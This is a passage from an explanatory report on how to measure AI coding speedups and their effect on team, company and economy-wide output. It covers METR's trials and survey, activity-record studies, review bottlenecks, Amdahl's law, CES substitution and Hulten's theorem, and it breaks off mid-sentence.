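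None of these numbers measures a capability gain. Part of the growth came from wider adoption. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to The Tribune. The two figures overlap, because a customer whose annual spending rose ninefold from $12,000 would newly pass the $100,000 threshold.

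Supply mattered too. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users complaining about strict limits on Claude Code. Anthropic doubled those limits after renting a data centre with 220,000 graphics processors, so people who had been hitting the limits could use more of the same model. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, even though three bugs had made Claude Code worse for several weeks from early March. Rising spending by existing customers is good evidence that they find the product useful, but it doesn't show how much better the models became.

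### Adjusting an estimate

A speedup estimate should use a task list fixed before the new system arrives, drawn from recently finished work and the backlog. The list should name individual tasks, because people also switch between tasks within a category. In METR's example, AI may make it five times faster to write a memo from source material supplied to Claude, but many of the memos people used to write needed other kinds of work. If people now write more of the memos that AI speeds up most, the recorded speedup can be 5x while the total time spent on memos stays the same, and the old memos may have become only slightly faster to write. METR therefore thinks Anthropic's economy-wide estimate is probably too high, even though it uses a pre-AI list of task categories.

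The estimate should include both bounds, which for the example team are 1.25x on the old list and 1.38x on the new one. When the bounds are this close, it makes little difference which one a manager uses. When they are far apart, as with the dashboard, the team should look at the few tasks that account for most of the gap and ask how many hours it would have been willing to spend on each.

It also has to check whether anyone wanted the extra output, for example whether users requested a change before AI made it quick, or used it afterwards. Suppose 40 of the team's 60 extra changes are worthless, and every other change is worth the hours it would take by hand. The week's output is then worth 180 hours of the old work instead of 220, and the value multiplier is 180/160 = 1.13x. That is below the lower bound of 1.25x, because the team spent nearly 22 hours on changes that nobody needed.

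## Measuring the speedup directly

The speedups calculated so far are based on success rates and assumed checking times. A direct measurement compares the hours people spend on real work with AI to the hours the same work would take without it. A person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so the hours without AI have to be estimated. The four common methods differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

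| Method | Source of the time without AI | Cost | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Similar tasks that people do by hand | High, since people have to work without AI | Misses the people and tasks that gain most |
| Survey | The worker's own guess | Low per person | People overestimate their gains |
| Activity records | Other workers, or the same workers earlier | Low once the records exist | Adopters differ from others, and counts can rise without more useful work |
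| Transcripts judged by a model | The model's guess | Low | Covers only work done with AI, and the guesses run high |

### METR's first trial

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks people do with AI. If the tasks done with AI take less time on average, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, AI caused the difference.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's first trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. One project was jsdom, an effort to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript (domenic.me). The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When allowed AI, they mostly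 used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. METR paid $150 an hour, so the developers' time alone cost about $74,000.

On average, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates. Adjusting for this gives the 19% slowdown mentioned in the first section, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

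Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their task times by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced them by 20%. That 20% reduction would mean they had worked 1.25x as fast with AI, but the measured figure was 0.84x. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, 39% for those in economics and 38% for those in machine learning. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

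In Becker and colleagues' screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines, probably contributed to the slowdown, but the trial was too small to confirm any single cause.

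Counting lines of code would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47/1.19).

Earlier trials had found that developers completed tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but the tasks were artificial exercises, such as building a very basic web server. METR's result is now dated because it measured early-2025 tools. The developers in the study also knew their code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that developers on small new projects might see a large speedup.

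### Why the follow-up trial is unreliable

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The 18% reduction in task time from the first section is for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include a slowdown.

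METR considers the results a poor guide to the real effect because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to agree to work without AI.

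A trial can understate the speedup if engineers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each. All ten take 25.6 hours with AI instead of 40, a speedup of 1.56x. If the engineer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial measures a speedup of 24/21.6 = 1.11x. Recruiting more engineers who do the same would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

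The trial had other problems, and they don't all push the estimate the same way:

| Problem | Probable effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI stay out | Too low |
| Developers withhold the tasks AI would speed up most | Too low |
| Lower pay | Too low, because more people and tasks stay out |
| Developers abandon tasks they have to do by hand | Too low, if they abandon the slowest ones |
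| Developers run several agents at once | Probably too low |
| Developers choose tasks that suit AI | Too high for the work they did before AI |
| Finished work differs in quality | Unclear |

Running several agents at once makes the time for any one task hard to define. A developer who works on something else while an agent runs may record the whole wait as time spent on the agent's task, which makes AI look slower than it is. Forgetting to count the time spent switching between tasks has the opposite effect. METR suspects that timing tasks one by one misses much of the benefit of working in parallel.

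The largest problems make the estimate too low, but nobody can work out by how much from the tasks developers submitted. TFD (2026) made a rough estimate in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated that AI reduced time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, TFD arrived at a 20% reduction, or a speedup of 1.25x. TFD doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess, and it isn't an upper limit, since a task that falls from 20 hours to two is a 90% reduction, far larger than any of those estimates.

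METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speedup from newer models as material but says this kind of trial is no longer reliable. METR's *Notes* list no new developer trial up to mid-November 2026.

### Asking people

A survey can include people who would never agree to work without AI. The survey METR published in May 2026 covered 349 technical workers, more than twenty times as many people as the first trial. METR paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each, for a total of roughly $49,000.

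The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, while the median answers about the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR designed two of the questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

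Looking back, respondents also put their value multiplier at 1.3x for March 2025, and they expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. The two groups did different work, but the similarity is a reason to doubt the later answers.

The sample may also be biased, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had stronger views on AI than those who didn't. METR's own staff gave low answers, and METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected their answers in the right direction.

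METR examined the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. After reviewing public work from two of them, it concluded that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it thought agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven, but these extreme answers are weak evidence about how far the typical respondent was off.

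Correcting survey answers by the error in the first trial gives different results depending on the method. A reported 3x speedup is a 67% saving in time. The developers in the trial overstated their time savings by 39 percentage points, and subtracting that leaves a 28% saving, or a 1.4x speedup. Expressed as a ratio, the same error is a factor of 1.49 (1.25/0.84), and dividing 3x by that gives 2x. The trial provides no basis for choosing between these corrections, and people may misjudge newer tools differently.

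METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the workers themselves. METR (2026) faulted a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and wording. When Anthropic employees put their speedup at up to 12x in informal polls in October, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

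### Activity records

Many companies already record code changes, reviews and completed tasks, so researchers can study thousands of workers without asking anyone to give up AI. But it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other differences between people who use it and people who don't.

Comparing each developer with their own earlier work removes fixed differences in skill, but it requires knowing when each person started using AI, which He and colleagues took from usage data the tools recorded. Other researchers have to infer AI use from traces in the code, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, notes that this can produce both false positives and false negatives. A company can also choose at random which developers get a tool. According to the Microsoft study, some of these experiments found no significant change in merged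 pull requests, while others found a significant rise.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds a gain. Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton studied records from over 700 software companies, as described in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams closed the tasks in their planning systems did not change significantly, and the tasks had not become larger or more complex.

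Sometimes an outside event changes who has access to a model, which comes closer to a randomised trial. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using Fable 5. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The paper compared the change in their results with the change among 8,908 developers who had not used Fable 5. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that changed both groups' results equally. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

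Hua also studied developers who moved to a new Claude model when it came out. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

Hua's title overstates this evidence. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only 5.5 points. The rate is also a poor measure of quality, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developers who wrote them and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The weekly count is a better measure, but it leaves out hours worked, so a developer who finishes the usual work by Thursday and takes Friday off shows no gain. The study does make it unlikely that a single model upgrade greatly increased the number of changes these developers finished in the first week.

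### Transcripts judged by a model

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, and a second model can read it and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and got the range of 1.5x to 13x given in the first section. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need for the parts that succeeded. METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. If someone typed in six such windows, or one hour, on work that GPT-5 estimated at four hours, the speedup is 4x.

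This takes few resources, doesn't require anyone to change how they work, and still works when someone runs several agents at once. The staff member with the largest speedup ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel caused the larger speedup.

The estimated time by hand is the least reliable input. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates, and they were usually within a factor of two to three. Most of the errors were overestimates, which make the speedup look larger. If the four hours above should have been two, the speedup is 2x instead of 4x. METR also asked several staff members how much faster they had worked on particular days, and every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts. Since people tend to overestimate their own gains, this suggests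 that the transcript estimates were well above the true speedup.

Transcripts also include work that nobody would have done by hand. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that this was true of three and a half of them, which made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Suppose a person spends ten hours with AI on work that would take 100 hours by hand, which is a 10x speedup. If 47 of those 100 hours are for work of no value, the person did 53 hours of useful work in ten hours, and the speedup is 5.3x. Epoch AI used models to estimate the engineering time behind OpenAI's Codex software, and it treats the result as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

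The method can distinguish a team that gains nothing from one that gains tenfold, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 1.2x speedup from a 1.5x speedup. Most purchasing decisions depend on differences of about that size.

### A trial the example team could run

The example team wants to know whether the seller's system is better than its current one. A trial comparing the two avoids the worst problem in METR's second trial, because nobody has to work without AI.

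The team's manager lists the changes planned for the next eight weeks, so that engineers can't hold any back. For each change, an engineer estimates in advance how many hours of coding it would take with the current system. Each engineer uses the new system for four of the eight weeks, chosen at random, and the current one for the other four. Switching by week instead of by task lets engineers run several agents at once without having to split their recorded hours between tasks. They work through the list in order and record their total coding hours, including the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. Reviewers who don't know which system an engineer used decide whether each change is good enough to merge.

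The result is the estimated hours of accepted work per hour actually spent. If the engineers complete 20 estimated hours of work in 16 hours with the new system, and 16 estimated hours in the same time with the current one, the new system's speedup is 1.25x. The team should count every week under the system it assigned, even if an engineer gave up on that system halfway through, because dropping those weeks would bring back the selection problem.

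METR's first trial gives an idea of how precise this would be. The width of its interval implies that, even after adjusting for the advance estimates, task times typically varied by a factor of about 1.85 in either direction. With that much variation, 320 changes would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a speedup of about 1.2x at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting 1.07x, the ratio left after the equal-cost comparison, would take about 2,600 changes, or more than a year of work. Both figures are optimistic because changes that one engineer makes in the same week aren't fully independent.

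The trial wouldn't measure the gain over working without AI. To measure that, the team could pay volunteers extra to do a fixed set of tasks without AI over a few days. METR is considering short, intensive, better-paid trials of this kind, though people who hate working without AI could still decline. The engineers should also say at the end of each week how much faster they felt. Comparing their answers with the measured result would show how accurate this team's impressions are, which would make later surveys more useful.

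The trial also would not show how much more the whole team would finish with the new system. The engineers review each other's code, so when those using the new system produce more changes, everyone has more to review, including colleagues still using the old system.

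## Working out an organisation's output when only some steps get faster

The example team's engineers spend 16 of their 40 hours a week coding. Faster coding doesn't speed up review, design, meetings or operations, and some of that work grows when the team writes more code. The gain in finished changes therefore depends on coding's share of the week and on whether the other work can keep up.

### Amdahl's law

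Suppose a piece of work takes time *T*, and AI speeds up a share *f* of it by a factor *s*. That share now takes *fT*/*s*, and the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall speedup = *T* / [(1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*] = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that can't run in parallel limit the gain from adding processors. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*). If AI speeds up 40% of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67x, even if that 40% takes no time.

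The share *f* must be measured by the time the work takes without AI. METR's researcher from the first section spent half of an eight-hour day coding with AI, at a 4x speedup. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so *f* is 0.8 and the overall speedup is 2.5x. Using 0.5 for *f* would understate the speedup as 1.6x.

### The example team's output

Each finished change takes 4 hours of coding and 2 hours of review. An engineer also spends 16 hours on design, meetings and operations, which adds 4 hours per change. A 2x coding speedup, as at a 75% success rate, reduces coding time to 2 hours per change.

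If time spent on design, meetings and operations grows in proportion to output, each change takes 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 hours instead of 10. An engineer finishes 40/8 = 5 changes a week instead of 4, so output rises 1.25x. Amdahl's law gives the same answer with *f* = 0.4 and *s* = 2.

If that other work still takes 16 hours regardless of how many changes the team finishes, 24 hours remain for coding and review. Each change takes 2 + 2 = 4 hours, so an engineer finishes 24/4 = 6 changes, or 1.5x as many.

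If engineers can't spend more than 8 hours a week on review, they still finish 8/2 = 4 changes a week, so output doesn't increase (a factor of 1.0).

Instant coding would raise output to 40/(2 + 4) = 6.67 changes if the other work grows with output, and to 24/2 = 12 if it doesn't. With review hours capped, output would still be 4.

| Coding speedup | Other work grows with output | Other work stays at 16 hours | Review stays at 8 hours |
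|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (the team's actual mix of changes) | 1.09x | 1.15x | 1.0x |
| 2x | 1.25x | 1.5x | 1.0x |
| 10x (the seller's claim) | 1.56x | 2.5x | 1.0x |
| Coding takes no time | 1.67x | 3x | 1.0x |

Most teams probably fall between the two middle columns, if reviewers can keep up. Operations work grows as the team ships more software, but a weekly staff meeting takes an hour whether the team finishes 40 changes or 60. To reach 1.5x, each engineer also has to spend 12 hours a week on review instead of 8.

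A team may be unable to add review hours because only a few senior engineers know a part of the code well enough to approve changes to it. If the engineers keep coding for 16 hours a week anyway, the team writes 80 changes a week and reviews 40. After four weeks, 160 changes are waiting, which would take four weeks to review. A manager who counted changes written would see output double, even though the team was finishing no more changes than before.

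These figures assume that an AI-written change takes no longer to review than any other. If reviewing one takes 3 hours instead of 2, the gain from a 2x coding speedup falls from 1.25x to 1.11x when the other work grows with output, and from 1.5x to 1.2x when it doesn't. If total review time is also capped at 8 hours, output falls to two-thirds of its old level.

### When a fast input can replace a slow one

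Organisations can partly make up for a slow step by doing more of a fast one. For example, engineers can build three quick prototypes instead of debating a design for a day, or have AI write more automated tests so that reviewers have less to check. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every step is essential and that no amount of extra code makes up for missing design or review.

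Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

*Y* = [*αX*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*E*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *Y* is output, *X* is the fast input, such as code, *E* is the slow input, such as reviewers' effort, and *α* is the weight on the fast input. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is close to zero, the team needs code and review in nearly fixed proportions, so extra code adds very little without extra review. When *σ* is above 1, enough code could in principle replace review altogether.

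Demirer and colleagues derive from this the gain in output when AI multiplies the fast input by *A* and the slow input stays the same:

output gain = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

The symbol *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the fast input rises by 1% from its level before AI. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *A*^*θ*. The table uses *θ* = 0.4, coding's share of the example team's hours.

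| Elasticity of substitution *σ* | Twice the code | Ten times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.25 | 1.15x | 1.19x | 1.19x |
| 0.5 | 1.25x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 1 | 1.32x | 2.5x | No limit |
| 2 | 1.36x | 3.5x | No limit |

Most values of *σ* give similar answers for a doubling, but for a tenfold increase the answers range from no gain to 3.5x. Two forecasters who agree about today's modest gains can therefore disagree widely about what much better AI would do. For very small gains, *θ* alone is enough to estimate the change in output, which is the idea behind Hulten's theorem about whole economies.

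The row for *σ* = 0.5 matches Amdahl's law, but under different assumptions. Amdahl's law assumes no substitution between steps, but assumes that people can move the hours they save to the slow steps. The CES formula assumes some substitution, but keeps the slow input fixed. With no substitution and no way to move hours, there is no gain, as happens to the example team when review hours can't rise.

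### From code to releases to users

Demirer and colleagues put *σ* at about 0.25 for software, based on how the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing a product. They measured output at six stages: lines of code, files, commits (saved bundles of related edits), pull requests, projects and releases. Autocomplete gives the cleanest test because it speeds up only the first stage. They found that *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 best matched its effects at the other five. The right-hand column below comes from applying the formula repeatedly, using each stage's gain as the next stage's *A*.

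| Stage | Measured rise with autocomplete | Rise from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, even unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10%. The fit is suggestive at best, since it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results and assumes every stage has the same *θ* and *σ*. It also assumes developers don't shift time to later stages, although they probably would.

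Coding agents increased output by more than the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. This fits the idea that agents also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. Less of the gain from a later step is lost before release, so a modest improvement there can increase releases more than a huge improvement in an early step.

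The study's headline comparison is a 180% rise in commits against a 30% rise in releases. Both totals add up separate estimates for different groups of developers. The 180% consists of about 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents working alongside the developer and 34% for agents working alone. The 30% excludes agents working alone, because the researchers couldn't isolate their effect on releases. Excluding them from both totals leaves about 145% against 30%, which is still a large gap.

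Some of the 109% may come from developers trying new tools when they are busy anyway. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI packaging tool, also made 23% more commits, and the researchers treat this as an upper bound on that bias. The effect on releases is less certain. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters but barely rose among adopters of OpenAI's Codex or of GitHub's agent that works alongside the developer. The study followed developers for only 30 weeks, and a release can come long after the code is written.

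User adoption is another limit, and the software team doesn't control it. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before coding agents spread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier decline.

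The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users and haven't given people better-matched alternatives. The second conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. We also can't tell from the data whether the extra apps are worse or just harder to find among so many.

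### A company that set out to double its pull requests

App stores show the result for a whole market. He et al. studied the company that set the June 2025 target of doubling merged pull requests, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Hua did, but in a staggered form because developers started using AI at different times. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer started, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is (26/20) / (22/20) = 1.18x.

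Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain then grew. In an analysis with looser controls for company-wide trends, the gain was 1.5x after three months and 2.0x after nine. The company's raw average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the company set its target. A trial of only a month or two would have measured little more than the initial jump.

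The researchers' main estimate of the AI effect by April 2026 is 1.46x, below the raw increase of 2.09x. The difference is a rise shared across the company. Part of that shared rise may also come from AI, because 36 of the 113 developers classed as non-users based on the tool logs had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The method assumes that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as everyone else. Their output was flat relative to that trend before they started, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that some changed other working habits in the same month they adopted AI. The baseline estimate is a 42% rise, averaged over the whole period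 after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with time. That is plausible, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than any of these numbers.

The reason the gain grew is also unclear. He and colleagues link it to accumulated use, but productive developers accumulate use faster, and three new models came out while use was climbing. When the researchers tested an invented model release in August 2025, they found as large an effect as for the real ones. Demirer and colleagues favour better models as the explanation. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits held steady for months and rose sharply only after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. A company that adopts AI late will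 have to wait months for the gain if experience drives it, but could catch up almost immediately if better models do.

### Review as the bottleneck

The number of pull requests at He and colleagues' company grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

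The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Since the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with such comments rose by a factor of about 3.1 × 21/39 = 1.7. Careful human review therefore grew roughly as fast as the number of reviewers and much more slowly than the amount of code. Over the same period, the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

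Review doesn't always change in this direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-source projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' work gets less independent review than human work if that developer counts as the author, and more if they count as a reviewer. Practitioners disagree about whether review is the bottleneck, but a team can check by measuring how long its own changes wait.

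### Redesigning the slow step

Critics of bottleneck arguments reply that organisations act to relieve a slow step. They can train more reviewers, automate part of the review, or stop requiring it for low-risk changes. The critics are partly right, because Amdahl's law gives a limit for one way of working, and a company can change how it works. The company in the study by He and colleagues roughly doubled its pull requests per developer even though careful human review didn't keep pace.

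Suppose a third of the example team's changes no longer need human review, about the same share as at that company. With coding at 2x, an average change takes 2 hours of coding and 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 hours of review. If other work still takes 16 hours a week, an engineer has 24 hours left for changes and finishes 24/3.33 = 7.2 of them. That is 1.8x as many as before AI, compared with 1.5x if every change were still reviewed.

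That gain is real only if the skipped reviews would have caught few faults. If each skipped review saves 2 hours and a missed fault takes ten hours to fix, as in the earlier example, skipping review saves time as long as reviewers would have caught a fault in fewer than one in five of the unreviewed changes. Some faults take far longer to fix, so the team should choose which changes can skip review instead of letting that depend on the queue.

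The evidence on quality from He and colleagues is fairly reassuring. Besides the flat share of reversed changes, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they miss outages, faults nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers say they can't rule out such problems.

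The company also didn't make careful human review any faster. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company-wide figure recovered only because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. A team that must have humans review every change, for example because of safety rules, should not expect the same gain.

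Redesign takes time and money too. The rise took ten months, and the company's monthly spending on Claude Code grew from $42 to $856 per developer. At 44 pull requests per developer a month, the later figure works out to about $19 per pull request, not counting engineers' time.

After a team removes one bottleneck, another limits its output. If coding and review took no time, the example team would still spend 4 hours per change on design, meetings and operations, assuming that work grows in proportion to output. Each engineer could then finish at most ten changes a week, a gain of 2.5x.

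### Experimental compute in AI research

Computing power may be a bottleneck in AI research, though it rarely is for ordinary software teams. Researchers test ideas by training models, and better coding tools don't supply the computing power this takes. If AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute but the experiment occupies thousands of processors for a week, the number of processors may limit progress. This matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development.

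More or better thinking might partly replace computing power. Researchers with more time to plan could choose their experiments better or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a test near full scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, which supports the sceptics because a small experiment would have understated its value.

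Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research staff and research compute. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute compute for staff should buy much more compute per employee, so they estimated *σ* from the size of that response.

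In their baseline model, *σ* is 2.58, so extra research effort can readily replace compute. Their alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. A company that doubles its research compute while its largest models also double in size can't run any more of these experiments. In that model, *σ* is −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra research effort is useless without more experiments.

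Suppose AI increases research effort tenfold while computing power stays fixed, with *θ* set to 0.5 for illustration. The CES formula gives 4.6 times as much effective research if *σ* is 2.58, but no increase if *σ* is close to zero.

The data are not enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of near-full-size experiments per large training run in every year. The alternative model is meant to measure how companies trade staff against such experiments, but the number of experiments never varies in the data. The baseline model doesn't depend on that number, but it leaves out the possibility that larger models need larger experiments. Both models also rely on estimated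 salaries and on headcounts that include staff who do no research.

The data end before AI did much of the research work, so even a precise estimate might not apply now. A better test would give research teams the same AI tools but different computing budgets, and compare how much progress each team makes.

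## Estimating the effect on a whole economy

Estimating AI's effect on national productivity requires adding up gains across thousands of kinds of work. Most estimates do this with Hulten's theorem, and they differ mainly because their inputs differ.

### Hulten's theorem

If AI makes a task slightly cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by about the size of the saving multiplied by the task's share of total cost. Adding this up over all tasks gives the total gain. For labour productivity, the weights are shares of the national wage bill:

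gain = Σ (task's share of wages) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

For small changes, the change in a quantity's natural logarithm (ln) is almost the same as its percentage change. If certain tasks account for 10% of wages and AI makes them 5% faster, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

The theorem assumes competitive markets and is reliable only for small changes. Coding takes 40% of the example team's hours. If coding becomes 1.1 times as fast, the formula gives a gain of 0.4 × ln 1.1 = 3.8%, the same as Amdahl's law. If it becomes ten times as fast, the formula gives 0.4 × ln 10 = 0.92, which means 2.5 times the output, while Amdahl's law gives 1.56 times.

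The two answers differ because a task's share of cost changes as the task gets cheaper. The formula is exact for large changes only if the shares stay constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the slow tasks become bottlenecks and the formula overstates the gain. The formula also gives no weight to new tasks, because nobody spent money on them before AI.

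### Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% a year

In November 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic applied the theorem to 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. They had Claude read each transcript and estimate how many hours a competent professional would have needed for the work. Claude also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including reading, thinking and checking. The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI reduced task times by about 80%. The saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports.

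Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Claude estimated the share of the working week that each task takes. For programmers, it estimated that writing and maintaining code takes 23%. Tamkin and McCrory weighted each task by this share multiplied by the occupation's share of US wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

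METR condenses the calculation into two numbers. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, and an 80% time saving is a 5x speedup, so

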